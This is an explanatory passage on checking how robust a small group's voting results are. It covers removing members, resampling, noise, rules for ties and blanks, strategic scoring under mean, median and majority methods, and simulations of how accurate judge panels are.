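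B, the median winner, is the easiest to unseat. If one of its five supporters lowers B's score from 2 to 1, all three medians are 1 and majority judgment's tie-break puts B last. Under the mean and majority comparisons, changing one score by one point can produce a tie for first place but can't put another option ahead.

For larger groups, *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) gives a simple count for Condorcet winners. If a winner's closest comparison has a margin of Δ votes, the winner loses that comparison when ⌊Δ/2⌋ + 1 of the people who prefer the winner reverse those two options, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, a 20-vote lead becomes a 2-vote loss if 11 of those people change their minds.

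A group also needs to test random changes to the ballots, because the smallest change that alters the result doesn't show how likely the result is to change by accident. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) tested simulated elections by randomly swapping neighbouring candidates on the ballots. Some candidates who had won by fewer than ten points under the Borda count kept winning after many swaps, while others with similar leads soon lost.

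### Removing members and rescaling

Removing one member from each bloc in turn covers all nine cases, because everyone in a bloc gave the same scores.

| Member removed | Mean order | Median order | Majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two (2, 2, 0) | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| One of the three (1, 2, 2) | A, then B and C tied | A, C, B | A and C tied, then B |
| One of the four (1, 0, 1) | A and B tied, then C | B, C, A | C, then A and B tied |

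If either of the two members who scored C at 0 had not taken part, all three methods would have given the same order.

This test puts the median at a disadvantage because it leaves an even number of scores. Without one of its supporters, B has four 2s and four 0s. Majority judgment uses the lower of the two middle scores, which is 0, although the upper one is still 2. Removing members two at a time avoids this problem. The test also doesn't show whether a group should worry when one member's scores decide the result, since some member's scores have to decide a close vote.

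Rescaling, which put C first by mean in the earlier section, can show that an option's lead depends on how widely members spread their scores, but not whether those who spread them widely cared more. It also can't test the majority order, which never changes when a group rescales.

### Random groups and random errors

Resampling means drawing nine members at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and working out the orders again. With only three kinds of member, we can calculate the exact chance of each result.

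| Method | A first | B first | C first | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39% | 19% | 28% | 13% |
| Median, with majority judgment | 18% | 60% | 22% | Under 1% |
| Majority comparisons | 21% | 9% | 50% | 19% |

The winner by mean finishes alone in first place in fewer than half of the draws. These figures matter most if the nine people are a sample, such as the members of a large club who happened to return the form. If they are the whole club, there is no sampling error, and the test measures only how much the result depends on the mix of opinions.

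The noise test adds a separate random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to every score. That is a tenth of the scale in either direction, the same proportion Barbaro and Kurella used in running both random tests on 253 national elections. On a scale of 0 to 2, noise this small can break a tie but can't reverse a preference.

- By mean, A stays first about 96% of the time.
- By median, B always stays first, but A ranks above C 53% of the time, so second place is close to a coin toss.
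- By majority comparisons, C beats both rivals 60% of the time, A does so 23% of the time and B 3%. The other 13% are cycles.

B's median therefore stays the same when everybody makes small errors, but a one-point change by one supporter can move it. The majority result looks unstable here only because every member has a tie that the noise can break. If the members really are indifferent, breaking those ties adds preferences they don't have, so the group should also run the test with the ties left in place. In this example, the majority order then never changes.

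Both random tests assume that errors are independent. If a misleading description made everyone score B too high, neither test would detect it.

### Other rules for ties and blanks

The last check is to repeat the calculation under each reasonable rule for ties and blanks. In the median order, C is above A under majority judgment but below A under Fabre's three rules, so their order depends only on the tie-break.

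Suppose B's four 0s had been blanks that the software stored as 0. Leaving them out would give B a mean and a median of 2. B would also beat A 3–0 and C 2–0, so it would come first by every method. If changing the rule for blanks changes the order this much, the group has to ask those four members what they meant, because recalculating won't settle it.

### Reporting an unsettled ranking

A group can report a range of places for each option alongside its ranking. The next table gives the range across the original result and the nine removals, counting ties as the higher place.

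| Option | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| C | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1 |

If the group had chosen majority comparisons in advance, its delegate would cast C, A, B. To be honest with the members, the delegate would also tell them that C beat A by 3–2 with four members indifferent, that one member could have reversed that result, and that A came first by mean and B came first by median.

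Longer lists often have some settled places. For the 2019 Styrian poll, a cautious report would place the Greens first, the FPÖ sixth, and the four closely matched parties in a shared range from second to fifth. The ballot may still have to put those four in a strict order, but the members will know that this order means little.

### Scoring to win

Members can also change their scores on purpose. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which every non-trivial voting rule is open to manipulation, even by a single voter. The smallest change that alters the ranking may not be a strategic one, because members only have a reason to make changes they would gain from. A member who honestly gives B a 0 has no reason to raise it to 2 and make B win.

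Under the mean, the usual strategy is to exaggerate. The three members who prefer B and C to A gave A a 1. As the section on means showed, if one of them gave A a 0 instead, all three options would tie. If two of them did, A would fall behind by 9 points to 10. If all nine members stretched their scores to the ends of the scale, the totals would match the rescaled ones and C would win. Rescaling therefore also shows what would happen if everybody exaggerated, at least when no member places an option between their best and worst.

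The four members who gave B, the median winner, a 0 can't lower its score further, but two of them can defeat it by raising C from 1 to 2. C then has five 2s and a median of 2, the same as B's, and wins the tie-break.

In this example, only two members want a winner other than C, and they can't prevent C's majority win by misreporting their scores because they already score C below both A and B. In the earlier cycle, which the usual methods resolve in favour of C, misreporting an order can help. If the two members who rank A, B, C swap A and B on their ballots, B beats both rivals 5–4, and those two members get their second choice instead of their last.

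Balinski and Laraki claim that the median is the best defence against strategic grading, and their case is strong for a single option. They add the number of judges who could raise an option's final grade by changing their own to the number who could lower it, and take the largest possible total. With nine judges, that total is 18 for the mean and 10 for the median. All nine judges may be able to move a mean in the direction they want, but at most five can do so with a median.

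Rankings are harder to protect from strategic scoring. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method of this kind fully prevents it when judges care about the order, though the median offers partial protection. Suppose Y's median is above X's and a judge prefers X. The judge can raise X's median only if they scored X at or below it, and can lower Y's only if they scored Y at or above it. If both were true, the judge would have scored Y above X, which contradicts their preference. So the judge may be able to raise X's median or lower Y's, but not both.

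Laslier replies that voters can still benefit from exaggerating when two options share a median. A voter whose honest grades for both are above that median does nothing to separate them, but can help their favourite by grading the other below it. This is a serious objection for small groups with short scales, where medians often tie.

Voters can benefit from scoring strategically when the medians differ, too. Laslier gives an example loosely based on the 2000 US presidential election. It comes from Warren Smith, who runs the Center for Range Voting's website. In the example, 100 voters score three candidates from 0 to 20.

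| Voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

The medians are 4 for Gore, 6 for Nader and 0 for Bush, so Nader wins, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer someone else. If two of Gore's supporters had given Nader a 0 instead of a 6, Nader's lower median would have been 0 and Gore would have won. Voters who expected this would have a strong reason not to score honestly.

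Several American states and cities used Bucklin voting between about 1910 and 1930. It resembles the median but uses ranked ballots, and it elects the first candidate whom half the voters rank in a given place or higher. Many voters named only one candidate, and as far as Laslier knows, every place that adopted the system eventually dropped it. Laslier reads this as a warning about strategic voting, but concedes that voters may have been used to naming one person.

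The federation's count can also be manipulated, and a delegate with nine votes has the same power as a coalition of nine voters. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated eight voting methods and found instant runoff the least vulnerable to strategy. The Borda count and scoring were among the most vulnerable. Earlier studies that Durand reviews also favour instant runoff, which is surprising because gaining support can sometimes make a candidate lose under it. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) tested many ranked methods on data from Netflix and FairVote and found that closely related methods, such as ranked pairs and Schulze, are vulnerable at very similar rates.

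These studies measure how often a coalition could change the result if it knew how everyone else would vote. Laslier notes that the practical relevance of these figures is unproven, because real manipulators have to guess how others will vote. Members of a small club who discuss the options before scoring them can probably guess quite well.

### Small panels that make honest mistakes

A group cannot learn from these checks whether its ranking is right. Researchers can test that only if they assume that one option really is better and that members are trying to identify it.

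Libby and Glass (2010), in *The Calculus of Committee Composition*, compared adding up scores with majority rule on this basis. They had noticed that a skater at the 2006 US Junior Figure Skating Championship had a higher total than a rival, though only three of the nine judges preferred her. In their simulation, each judge's scores vary at random, but the average for competitor A is 1.16 times the average for competitor B. A single judge therefore scores A, the better competitor, higher 70% of the time. They simulated 100,000 panels of each size.

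When judges used similar scales, with average scores for B clustered around 7, adding up the scores was more accurate than majority rule. For nine judges, this set-up implies that the totals pick A about 94% of the time and majority rule about 90%. The totals do better because a judge who sees a clear difference between A and B usually scores them further apart.

The result reversed when judges' scales differed enormously. Libby and Glass modelled this case on genetic probes, where the average readings for B had a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 1,400. A few judges with huge numbers then dominate the total. In panels of more than 21 judges, a majority vote among judges who were right 65% of the time beat the summed scores of judges who were right 70% of the time. A fixed scale of 0 to 10 prevents such extreme differences, so most clubs are probably closer to the first case.

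Adding judges doesn't always make a panel more accurate. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding judges who are right only 60% of the time makes the panel less accurate than the original three until 22 have been added.

The size of these differences depends on how accurate real judges are, which is hard to measure. Libby and Glass put the skating judges' accuracy at 76% by counting how often judges gave the official winner their highest score. This assumes the official winner was the best skater, so Libby and Glass call 76% an upper limit.

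*The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* (Hastie and Kameda, 2005) compared nine rules on a harder task, in which simulated group members had to find the most valuable of ten options. Nakawake, who later repeated the simulation in a thesis at Hokkaido University, describes the design. The options' true values varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 30. Each member saw three clues to each option's value, misread them to some degree, weighted them in their own way and chose the option with the highest estimate.

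The researchers measured how much value a group lost by not choosing the best option. Their majority rule chose the option that most members put first.

| Group size | Most first choices | Best member decides | Random member decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.80 | 5.29 | 7.00 |
| 12 | 4.15 | 4.76 | 7.09 |

According to Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority!*, averaging everyone's estimates and counting first choices were the most successful rules over a wide range of conditions. They performed about equally well, although averaging needs ten estimates from each member and counting first choices needs only one. Choosing the Condorcet winner did no better than counting first choices. An experiment with psychology students gave similar results.

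Nakawake reproduced the main figures but found that the majority's advantage over the best member depended on how badly members misread the clues. Hastie and Kameda had fixed the standard deviation of that error at 20. When Nakawake reduced it below 15, following the best member worked better than following the majority.

The simulated members all want the same thing and disagree only because they make mistakes, which cancel out as the group grows. That is a fair model of a panel estimating which grant proposal will produce the best research, but members of a club choosing between a new roof and a youth programme may understand both options perfectly and still want different things, so the model fits them poorly.
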